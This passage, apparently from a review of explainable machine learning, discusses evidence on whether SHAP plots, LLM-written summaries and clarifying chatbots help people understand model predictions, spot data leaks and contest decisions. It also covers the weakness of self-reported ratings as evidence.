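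Written summaries can make a plot easier to understand. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which a SHAP or LIME plot with a summary by ChatGPT significantly improved users' comprehension, while a result with no explanation scored lowest. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), people with little experience of machine learning struggled with a SHAP plot for a prediction about a battery's condition and found a chatbot's text easier to understand. But everyone saw the plot first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. These studies relied at least partly on users' own ratings of their understanding. A fluent summary could also make a misreading more convincing, for example by telling a loan applicant to change the feature with the most negative score.

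A label or summary of the score alone can't show an applicant with too many credit accounts that they should close one, or show whether a zero hides two large effects that cancel. Xuan and colleagues address this limit with a chatbot. When a user asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot states what the explanation covers and why the user's conclusion doesn't follow, then provides another explanation that does answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both from local feature scores and from plots of how the output varies with one feature.

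### Where the scores helped

Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which people who had seen Shapley-based explanations were significantly better at predicting a model's output. This is evidence that the explanations helped people understand the model. It is compatible with the lack of improvement at spotting false alarms, because someone may learn how a model behaves and still not know whether it is right about a particular case.

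The scores can also help with debugging. In Kaur and colleagues' study, only people with high incomes had a missing age replaced by 38, so an age of 38 became evidence of a high income. This is a form of data leak, in which an input gives away the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Predictions rose sharply at that age, and four of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd. An engineer doesn't need to interpret the score precisely, because a strange value only has to prompt a look at the data. The evidence is modest, since the four could have used either tool and no comparison group worked without one.

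Weerts and colleagues describe another sensible use. One group of students saw that the model's confidence was low mainly because the person had a capital gain. That seemed to them a poor reason to expect a lower income, so they gave the low confidence less weight. The score helped them question a step in the model's calculation, although the students' overall accuracy didn't improve.

People affected by a decision may benefit in a similar way. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some found SHAP plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they could be misleading. But participants thought the plots could be of some use to customers who wanted to contest a decision, by showing them "where to further inquire".

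Favourable ratings are much weaker evidence. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit. Many of the cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP because it agreed with their experience, and such agreement can please a reader who doesn't know what the score measures. One of them, for example, had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most relevant feature.

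Self-reports may not show how people use an explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tested four types of explanation and found no correlation between how useful physicians said the explanations were and how much attention they gave them. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at the explanations accompanying the unsafe ones. A study of understanding therefore needs questions with known answers. For some of them, the right answer should be that it can't be determined from the explanation, as in Xuan and colleagues' online study.
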